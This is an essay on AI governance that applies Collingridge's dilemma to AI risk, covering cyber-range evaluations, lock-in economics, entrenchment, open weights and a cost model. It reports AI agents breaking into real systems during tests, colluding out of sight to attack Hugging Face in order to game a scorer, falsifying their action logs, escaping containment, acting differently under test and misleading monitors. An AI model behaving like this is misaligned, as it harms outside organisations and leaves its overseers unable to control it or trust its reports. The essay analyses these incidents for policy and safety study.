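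Other risks depend on how people behave. For example, drivers whose cars use less fuel drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. When a capability can help or harm depending on who uses it, regulating the technology may miss the danger, but regulating its use means policing a great many people. Technologies that nobody can define clearly are even harder to regulate. Researchers easily got round clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research by slightly changing what they did.

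### Where AI's risks fit

In about 2016, Parson put AI in his category of weakly defined technologies. This accurately describes the word "AI", and Parson would expect disputes like Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 covered the wrong models. But his categories are rough and overlapping, and particular AI risks fit different ones.

Hacking by AI mostly relies on familiar mechanisms. The intruder is new, but security experts know how intruders enter networks and what they do there. AI help with making a biological weapon is similar, since the pathogen would spread by known biology no matter who designed it.

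An accident while a company is developing a model looks more like a danger from research, because only a few highly skilled organisations do the work. But control is weaker than it was for recombinant DNA. The scientists Parson describes depended on public money, which came with conditions, whereas AI companies largely pay for their own research and intend to sell the results.

One newly identified mechanism of risk is a model pursuing a task in ways its developers would forbid, and the debate about it already involves both sincere disagreement and commercial interest. Other concerns, such as mass persuasion or people's dependence on AI companions, depend on how people respond.

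The knowledge premise therefore holds more for some questions about AI than for others. Tests before release can show what a model can do and, to some extent, what it tends to do. They show much less about how people, companies and governments will behave once they have it.

### Measuring hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests some models before the public can use them. It measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as simulated networks built by experts for a model to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company.

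AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as an imitation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Corporate, management and research systems sit in separate zones, and software on the machines watches for attacks. Earlier ranges had a planted weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy does not. Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance.

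AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares three OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

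The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on any earlier range. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer.

AISI gives many reasons not to treat the result as a forecast of real attacks. It had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was on duty to respond to an intruder, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no real users and none of the cloud services on which most companies rely. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test doesn't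 establish marginal risk as most researchers use the term.

Another evaluator, Irregular, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On evasion, presumably avoiding detection, the model scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are compatible with the Zero Energy result, because Zero Energy had no human defenders for a model to evade. A government that had seen only one evaluator's findings would have judged the danger differently.

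These results concern a dangerous ability that experts can measure, and any of the runs could have had the opposite result. Andreessen could reasonably have had something like this in mind when he asked for a testable hypothesis. The results are still not a mature theory, since they give no probability of catastrophe and nobody predicted from general principles that GPT-6 Astra would succeed where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed.

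### When the tests themselves went wrong

Developers also learned about their models in 2026 from accidents during testing. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases where its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to find hidden information on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The cases covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

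Even finding the cases was difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of such exercises and found three. It came across the fourth, from January, while gathering material for outside investigators. It then scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which put malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms checking new uploads. One machine leaked login details, which the model used to enter the firm's database.

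In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and the company took this to be what they believed. By September it had tested that explanation and largely abandoned it. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled new evidence that way in about 1% of its actions.

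The researchers also replayed parts of the incident and added signs that the systems were real. At one point, these signs increased how often the model acknowledged that its target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its original route only after being told unmistakably that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless about harm. It could not find a single cause in the model's training.

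This experimental work on a mechanism of harm overturned an earlier explanation within weeks. To see how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

OpenAI had a larger accident in July 2026, when it set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a hacking benchmark in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

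METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two people from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and the full records of about 1,300 agents. The agents had mostly been looking for a way to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check whether they had found their answers by the intended method, but OpenAI had never built such a check.

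More than 90% of the agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it went beyond their tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. About 7% falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never intended to release. So the evidence, and the harm to another company, came without any public use of the model. The evidence did require large-scale use, though. Testers who examined agents one at a time would have missed much of what METR found, because the agents reached some results only by working together. A company can run thousands of agents privately, so it may learn things about AI that Collingridge would have expected a society to learn only after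 a technology had spread.

### If serious evidence arrives before release

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week and rated it "Critical" for hacking ability under its own safety framework. Something similar had happened with its predecessor. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said, before the model's release, that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra.

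The knowledge premise is false for hacking ability, so defenders of the Collingridge reply cannot argue that nobody could have known about this danger before wide use. Critics of the reply also have to accept that there is evidence of the danger. Even Lofgren's standard of demonstrable risk looks easier to meet now that models have broken into real companies.

Critics of the reply can also argue that if tests give early warning, a government could wait for a bad result and then restrict that particular model, which would spare harmless models from rules based on guesswork. This is a good argument, and much more modest than the demand for mature theory. But it assumes that someone tests every dangerous model, reports the results and has the authority to act on them.

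In 2026 much of this depended on companies' choices. AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra became public only on 1 December, after the launch. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with METR beforehand, and could remove confidential material from the report. METR says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected its judgement in drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions. METR also reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack.

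So part of what looks like Collingridge's information problem is about who holds the information. Waiting would not solve that part, but requiring tests and reports might.

A government also needs more than a bad test result to decide what to do. AISI had switched off safeguards that OpenAI's customers cannot switch off, so the launch may have been reasonable if those safeguards work. To judge whether it was, a regulator would need tests of the safeguards as well as the model.

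### What tests can miss

Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did. The company had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permissible solution. It has now added one but expects other gaps to remain, since nobody can list all the situations in which a model might misbehave.

A warning had appeared before release, but it was too weak for anyone to recognise as important. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries. In some exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now regards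 leaving out the exercises as a mistake.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. In every simulated run where a Claude model did severe harm, its reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way. Anthropic therefore cannot say how far the 31% and 33% rates apply to the real world. The true rates could be lower, since the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and a real environment would contain fewer clues suggesting it was staged. They could also be higher, because a model that recognises a test may behave better until the test is over. The physicists who measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse did not have this problem, because nitrogen behaves the same way in an accelerator as in the atmosphere.

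Reading a model's reasoning helps, but the reasoning can mislead. Anthropic checked whether one of the AI models it uses for monitoring would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify them as harmless. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

If researchers understood how a model works inside, they would not have to rely on its behaviour or written reasoning. Interpretability research tries to provide this understanding. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into components that people can interpret and describing how these combine to produce behaviour. Such an account would be the closest thing in AI to the physics behind the atmospheric calculation, because it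 might let researchers predict what a model would do in untried conditions.

A complete account has proved difficult, and on 3 December 2026 the team announced that it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year before that announcement. These decisions suggest that the people best placed to produce a full theory don't expect one soon enough to rely on, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

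Lindsey also reports that models are becoming harder to supervise from outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In this respect, knowledge of AI may be getting worse as the technology advances, whereas Collingridge assumed that experience would improve knowledge of a technology.

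### Experiments on reactions to future technology

Laboratory tests of a model, however good they become, cannot show how a society will react to it. Parson suggests that risk assessment include more speculative questions, such as how people might want to use a capability, while keeping the speculation disciplined. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose an experimental method for doing this, which they present as one way out of the Collingridge dilemma.

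In Rahwan and colleagues' method, researchers simulate a technology that does not yet exist and place present-day volunteers in the simulation. They assign the volunteers to different versions of the future, perhaps with different regulations, and measure what the volunteers do as well as what they say. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that if psychologists had done this with social media before it existed, they might have noticed that users compared themselves unfavourably with others or that outrage made opponents seem more extreme.

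The three psychologists' main example is the self-driving car. From 2016 they and others asked people what such a car should do when it cannot avoid a collision and must put someone at risk. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred cars that put passengers first. A later online experiment collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. The psychologists say this work informed policy recommendations and later legislation before anyone could buy a fully autonomous car.

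In experiments on AI agents, volunteers played repeated games in which each side gains from cooperation but can profit by betraying the other. They cooperated less with cooperative machines than with people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Researchers ran these experiments about a decade ago, before AI agents were common, which is some evidence that experiments can reveal a technology's risks before it is widely used.

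Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their approach. Experimenters normally ask whether a laboratory result holds in the real world, but the world these experiments concern does not exist and may never. People are also poor at predicting their own feelings, even in situations they know well.

There is another limit, which their favourite remark about science fiction illustrates: a good story should predict the traffic jam as well as the car. Traffic jams result from millions of drivers, along with road builders and employers, adjusting to one another over years. A government can learn from an experiment whether people will trust an AI adviser, but very little about whether banks will come to depend on the same few models or whether rival states will cut corners on safety. The knowledge premise remains largely true for these effects.

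### Whether waiting would produce agreement

Collingridge later gave a reason to doubt that knowledge would settle anything, even if it arrived in time. In *Science Speaks to Power* (1986), he and Colin Reeve argued that scientists reach agreement only when they are free to choose their own problems and share the standards of a single discipline. The consequences of mistakes must also be small, so that colleagues criticise one another's work only in moderation.

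A policy dispute removes all of these conditions. The government chooses the question, which usually crosses several disciplines, and a wrong answer could ruin an industry or kill people. Each side has a strong motive to attack the other's evidence. Since every study has weak points, the attacks succeed, and further research gives the experts more to argue about. Collingridge and Reeve called this the over-critical model. They also described an under-critical model, in which everyone already accepts a policy and poor research in its favour passes with little scrutiny.

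AI catastrophe fits the over-critical model well. The question spans computer science, security, psychology and economics, and a great deal of money is at stake. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the forecasts of experts and superforecasters remained far apart. Even inside Anthropic, researchers with the same records sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of its own reasoning.

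The argument is too strong as a general law. Chemists did agree that chlorine destroys ozone, even though a large industry had reasons to resist, and doctors agreed that smoking causes lung cancer. In both cases, better measurements gradually reduced disagreement. The same could happen with AI's hacking ability, because evaluators can repeat each other's tests. Agreement is much less likely on the probability that people will lose control of AI, which no test measures.

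If Collingridge and Reeve are right about that probability, a critic who wants experts to agree on it before anyone takes precautions will wait forever. Their argument is equally a problem for anyone who wants to base precautions on expert consensus. But governments sometimes act without that consensus. In 1983 a British royal commission recommended moving to lead-free petrol, and the government accepted, while researchers were still disputing whether low exposures to lead harmed children's intelligence.

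AI also changes while people study it. Chemists investigated the same CFC molecules for decades, but a finding about one AI model may not hold for the next. Anthropic gave its January incident less attention partly because the model was old and the company had since changed its training considerably. METR could not run experiments on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access either. Zero Energy probably took longer to build than most of the models it was meant to challenge will stay current.

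Some findings may remain useful even if the models tested are soon obsolete. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and tried it on eight of its released models, none of which carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards carried it out in 38% of runs. This supports the claim that rewarding cheating in training makes later attacks more likely, and other laboratories can test that claim on other models. A theory of AI risk could be built from many results of this kind.

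AI may also speed up the research. In Anthropic's search for incidents, Claude reviewed millions of records, far more than people could have read in the time. At OpenAI, METR's team of three reviewed more than a thousand very long records in six days by giving much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models. If AI can take on more of this work, safety research that would have taken years could take months, and waiting for better science would look more reasonable than it did in 1980.

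For now, people have to check AI agents' work carefully. METR describes its agents as often unreliable, and their search for falsified records missed several cases. The agents were also looking for things people had asked them to find. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the Mythos 5 incident, so an automated researcher that relied on people to tell it what to look for would probably have missed the problem too.

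## Judging how hard AI would be to change later

The Collingridge reply also assumes that wide use makes AI hard to change. Whether this is true depends on what someone wants to change. A company can withdraw one model more easily than it can alter how it trains and tests all of them, and no single company can change the direction of the whole industry.

*Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience* notes that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". He was more specific about what makes a technology inflexible, and those causes can serve as a checklist for AI.

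### Collingridge's causes of inflexibility

The best-known reason technologies become hard to change is that they depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. A city that built its homes far from its jobs because people owned cars cannot give up cars without moving the homes or the jobs.

Genus and Stirling think that writers on responsible innovation have neglected the other causes. One is competition between firms, states or blocs. Collingridge thought competition could reduce the number of alternatives, because rivals who all expect the same future compete to get there first and stop exploring other routes.

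Collingridge called another cause the hedging circle, and his example was energy forecasting. Planners feared a shortage most, so they forecast generous growth in demand and built large central power stations to meet it. Consumers responded to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which made the forecast look right. Expanding the system therefore seemed safer than building smaller local plants or using energy more efficiently. Genus and Stirling say that later experience showed this reasoning to be a fallacy.

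Collingridge also blamed dogmatic experts. People with a stake in an established technology can avoid criticism when nobody independent examines their work. He thought scientific experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that commissioned them. In the 1930s, for example, officials set an incorrect limit for safe lead exposure based on the findings of one leading authority.

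The last cause is scale. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such projects may be economical once running, but their owners discover mistakes late. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owners find out only after ten years whether they needed it. They also face a high control cost, Collingridge's term for the cost of applying a remedy.

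### How a lead becomes permanent

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modeled mathematically how a market can get stuck with one technology. He assumed increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. This can happen because engineers improve it with experience or because users benefit from sharing a standard.

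Suppose firms arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A firm's preferred technology is worth 12 to it and the other is worth 5. Each firm that adopts a technology adds 2 to that technology's value for every later firm.

1. At first each firm follows its own preference, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with every arrival, as if someone were tossing a coin.
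2. Once A is four ahead, a firm that prefers B gains 8 from A's larger following and loses 7 by giving up its preference. It chooses A.
3. Every later firm does the same, and A's lead can only grow. If B gets four ahead, the same thing happens in B's favour.

When two technologies start even, one locks in after 16 adoptions on average. If technology A leads by d adoptions, with d between −4 and 4, its chance of winning is (d + 4)/8. That chance is one half at the start and three quarters if A happens to get two adoptions ahead.

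The example also shows why delay makes control more expensive. Once A has locked in, a government must pay a firm that prefers B a subsidy of more than 2d − 7 to choose it, where d is A's lead. That is just over 1 when A leads by four, over 33 when it leads by twenty, and over 193 when it leads by a hundred. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) warns that small subsidies won't revive the loser and that large ones may drive out the winner.

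Lock-in does not always follow. If the gains from adoption level off, two competing technologies can both survive. Some technologies even become less attractive as they spread, as hydropower does when the good dam sites run out.

Nuclear power may be a real case of lock-in. Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light-water reactors came to dominate largely because they were adopted early and heavily developed, although experts considered them inferior to other designs. Something similar could happen in AI if developers settled on a type of model that is hard to inspect and built every later tool around it. But Arthur's model concerns which of two rival technologies wins, so it cannot be used to judge whether a society could do without both.

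### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past constrains the present but deny that markets often get stuck with an inferior product when people could have known better. Many early choices do no harm, and people regret others only because of something they learned later. To prove a market failure, an economist has to find an improvement that people knew about and could have made but did not.

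Liebowitz and Margolis test this on one of Arthur's examples. The first adopter gains 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice for everyone once it has more than thirty adopters. Arthur concluded that everyone would choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis ask what the adopters know. If they know the figures and expect a large market, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows the figures, choosing A is bad luck rather than an avoidable error. If only B's owner knows them, the owner can pay early adopters to join and recover the money later, since B will create more wealth in the end. So a harmful and avoidable lock-in requires someone who knows which technology is better but fails to profit from that knowledge.

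The video recorder was a favourite example of lock-in, because people remembered Sony's Betamax as better than VHS, the format that beat it. Liebowitz and Margolis found the two formats technically almost identical. The main difference was that the larger VHS cassette held more tape and so could record for longer, which buyers wanted. Sony had the American market nearly to itself for almost two years, yet VHS was outselling Betamax within months of going on sale there.

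This is a good objection to careless talk of lock-in, but it is weaker against Collingridge. His dilemma is about harms that nobody could foresee, which Liebowitz and Margolis classify as regrettable but not inefficient. Such harms are still expensive to undo. Their remedy also relies on someone making money from the better option. Buyers will pay for longer recordings, but much of the benefit of a safer AI model goes to third parties the developer cannot charge, such as the companies whose systems Claude models broke into during tests.

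### Wealth and political pressure

Political pressure can keep an activity going even after scientists have warned about it. *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) argues that people tend to overexploit natural resources because wealth, or the prospect of it, gives them political power, which they use to keep exploiting. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this argument as a companion to Collingridge's. In Parson's paraphrase, political forces push for an optimistic reading of whatever is uncertain.

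The California sardine fishery shows how this happens. State scientists warned early on that catches could not grow without limit and recommended an annual quota. The industry opposed the quota and found other scientists who would say that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. The sardine population later collapsed, and in 1993 experts were still arguing about the cause.

Ludwig and colleagues also describe a ratchet. In good years, nothing stops fishing companies from buying more boats and building more processing plants. In bad years, jobs and investments are at stake, so there is strong pressure against cutting back. The companies ask the government for help and often get subsidies, which keep too many boats at sea.

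Ludwig and colleagues go too far in claiming that overexploitation is inevitable, and one of their own cases counts against it. Managers of Pacific salmon let more fish spawn and reduced catches on the high seas, and Alaska later had record catches, though ocean conditions also helped. Ludwig and colleagues also doubt that better science alone would solve the problem, because people have kept up destructive practices even when scientists understood them well. California's irrigators ignored an 1899 warning that irrigation would make their soil salty, although it had done so in Sumer 3,000 years earlier. If Ludwig and colleagues are right, a mature theory of AI risk might not be enough to make governments act, even if it arrived in time.

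### The causes applied to AI

| Cause | Question to ask | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | How much else would stop working without it? | A little in most workplaces, more in software |
| Competition | Can a firm or state hold back without losing ground? | For weeks, perhaps not for years |
| Hedging circle | Do suppliers build for demand that their own building helps to create? | Probably |
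| Expert dogmatism | Do its experts escape independent criticism? | Less than Collingridge feared |
| Scale | Are the units large, slow to build and expensive? | Yes for data centres, less so for models |
| Political pressure | Would a slowdown hurt investors, jobs or growth? | Yes, especially in the United States |

More than a billion people use AI, but many could stop without much trouble. A quarter of American businesses and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same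 share as before. By these figures, AI has spread widely, but most organisations do not yet depend on it.

Personal agents could change this, because people give them access to email, accounts and payments. In October, Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its Muse agent within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). An agent that handles someone's correspondence and shopping will be harder for them to give up than a chatbot.

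Investment in AI has gone further than dependence on it. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), Axios attributed the upward revision to that figure to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the building of AI infrastructure. This doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI, but it means a government that slowed construction would risk slowing the economy, which is the kind of pressure Ludwig and colleagues describe. Investors have also begun to organise politically. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, backed a super PAC.

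The companies building data centres have committed to buying chips well before they will use them. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). A company that has signed such agreements has a strong reason to find uses for the chips.

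This looks like the start of a hedging circle. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had so little spare computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A shortage like this makes building too little look more expensive than building too much, just as it did to the energy planners. It also shows that people already want more AI than OpenAI can supply, so at least some of the demand the company is building for is real. Collingridge's circle is hardest to escape when there is only one kind of supply, and AI has cheaper kinds. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes a model that passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost.

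Data centres also differ from Collingridge's power stations because the same chips can train a dangerous model or a safe one, whereas a nuclear plant's design fixes many of its dangers for decades. Heavy investment in hardware makes it hard to reduce the amount of AI, but it does much less to stop companies from changing how they train, test and monitor their models.

Expert dogmatism is weaker in AI than Collingridge's account suggests. In the 2024 survey, 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, so the field is not uniformly optimistic. A government institute also tests some of the strongest models. But the developers employ many of the leading experts and control much of the evidence.

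Rivalry between states is a stronger cause. In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. The two governments are talking, but until they agree on something specific, each can argue that holding back would let the other get ahead.

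### Evidence that AI can still change

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of the work that competition should have made hardest to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, called for caution because the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that the company would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI moved resources to safety work.

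The other pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model reached the internet from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The failure led the company to change how it worked within about two months. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training frontier models without live internet access, and a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

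These pauses support the assumption, which *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* finds in Collingridge, that people can control research much more easily than the market. They are weaker evidence about the industry's direction, because each lasted two weeks or less and OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, within four weeks of warning about it. OpenAI also chose both pauses itself, so they do not show that a government could have imposed them.

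OpenAI seems to think it cannot hold back alone for long. Siddiqui reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the company later described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and proposed common rules for when developers may go further. A company in this position may welcome regulation that also binds its competitors. It also has a commercial interest in rules it has helped write.

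The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot gave up some performance for safety despite competition from American and Chinese rivals. The previous model had scored 33%, so the change slowed the growth of a dangerous ability but did not stop it.

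Over longer periods, governments have regained control of technologies far more entrenched than AI. They phased out CFCs after decades of use. American coal power had the long-lived plants, heavy capital costs and political support on Collingridge's list. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that estimated deaths from its pollution fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 because of tighter controls, even though the country kept its coal plants.

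Coal fits Parson's finding that control often catches up when people understand how a technology does harm, and the same could happen with AI's hacking ability. But the coal figures also show how much harm a society may suffer in the meantime. Regulators had time to improve the rules because coal deaths came year after year, and a single catastrophe would not give them that time.

### Released weights

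A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw the model, repair it or refuse a customer. If the developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy, and the developer can no longer withdraw or repair those copies or control who uses them.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after releasing the model. Until then, Moonshot could still have corrected a mistake for every user. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi led the open-weight models on an independent index on 3 December. Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States have also published the weights of large models this autumn, so a restriction in one country would not stop releases elsewhere.

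Publishing a model's weights makes it sharply harder to control on the day of release, even if hardly anyone uses it. This differs from the entrenchment Collingridge described, in which control gets harder gradually as people come to depend on a technology. Arthur's subsidies would not help with published weights. A government might use them to persuade almost every user to switch to a safer model, but the few who wanted the old one for an attack would keep their copies.

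Developers can reduce the danger before release, as Moonshot tried to do. Leaving material out of training is probably harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, though someone with the weights, the missing material and enough computing power could train the model on it. After release, the largest models still need expensive hardware, and governments can regulate the companies that rent it out. An old model also becomes less useful for hacking as defenders get better tools. This is less clear for biological weapons, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than software patches.

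The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If this gap persists, a government that learns of a dangerous ability by testing a closed model has about that long to act before the ability appears in open-weight models, whose copies nobody can recall. The power problem is therefore most serious for open-weight models, and the deadline depends little on how many businesses use AI.

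### What is entrenched and what is not

A closed model is at most weakly entrenched. Its developer can switch it off, and newer models replace it within months. Customers would complain and some products would break, but many customers could move to a competitor. A model whose weights are public is harder to withdraw, because its developer cannot switch off the copies that others have downloaded.

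Companies can also still change their practices. Within weeks, OpenAI changed how it contains models during training, and Moonshot changed what it trained on. The usual obstacle is the disadvantage of acting alone, which a common rule could reduce. Governments have some power to impose such a rule, and in the European Union they can already restrict a model's access to the market.

The evidence for entrenchment is strongest for the industry's drive to build more capable models and more data centres to run them. Investment, supply contracts, state rivalry and political pressure all favour this expansion, and OpenAI's short pauses did not change its course. These pressures suggest that the expansion would be hard to stop, but no major government has tried to stop the growth of AI and failed, so nobody knows how strong the resistance would be. Only a small share of workers use AI daily, which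 suggests that resistance would currently come more from investors and governments than from people who could not do their jobs without AI.

The entrenchment premise therefore supports some early measures more than others. A government that may one day want to slow the whole industry has reason to worry about waiting, because each year of construction adds to the opposition. A government considering limits on releasing the weights of dangerous models has to decide before the weights are published, because it can't limit their release afterwards. Entrenchment is a weak reason to hurry a rule on how companies monitor their own agents, because companies could probably adopt it almost as easily next year. The better reason to hurry is the harm that unmonitored agents could do in the meantime.

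## Comparing early action with waiting, with numbers

A technology that will be hard to change later may still not justify early action, because the decision also depends on how likely the danger is, how burdensome the early measure is and whether it addresses the right problem. A simple two-period model can be used to compare these factors. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

### The basic comparison

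In the first period, a government either takes an early measure against a possible hazard or waits. In the second, it learns whether the hazard is real. If it is, and no early measure has dealt with it, the government acts late and averts part of the loss.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the hazard is real | 0.1 |
| L | Loss if the hazard is real and nobody acts | 1,000 |
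| E | Cost of early action, including any benefits it delays or prevents | 20 |
| q | Chance that early action is well aimed | 0.4 |
| F | Cost of late action (Collingridge's control cost) | 100 |
| s | Share of L that late action still averts | 0.5 |

Entrenchment raises F and lowers s. A measure with a high risk of misdirection has a low q.

1. If the hazard is real, a government that waited pays F and suffers the part of the loss that late action cannot avert. The total is K = F + (1 − s)L = 100 + 500 = 600.
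2. The hazard is real one time in ten, so the expected cost of waiting is pK, or 60.
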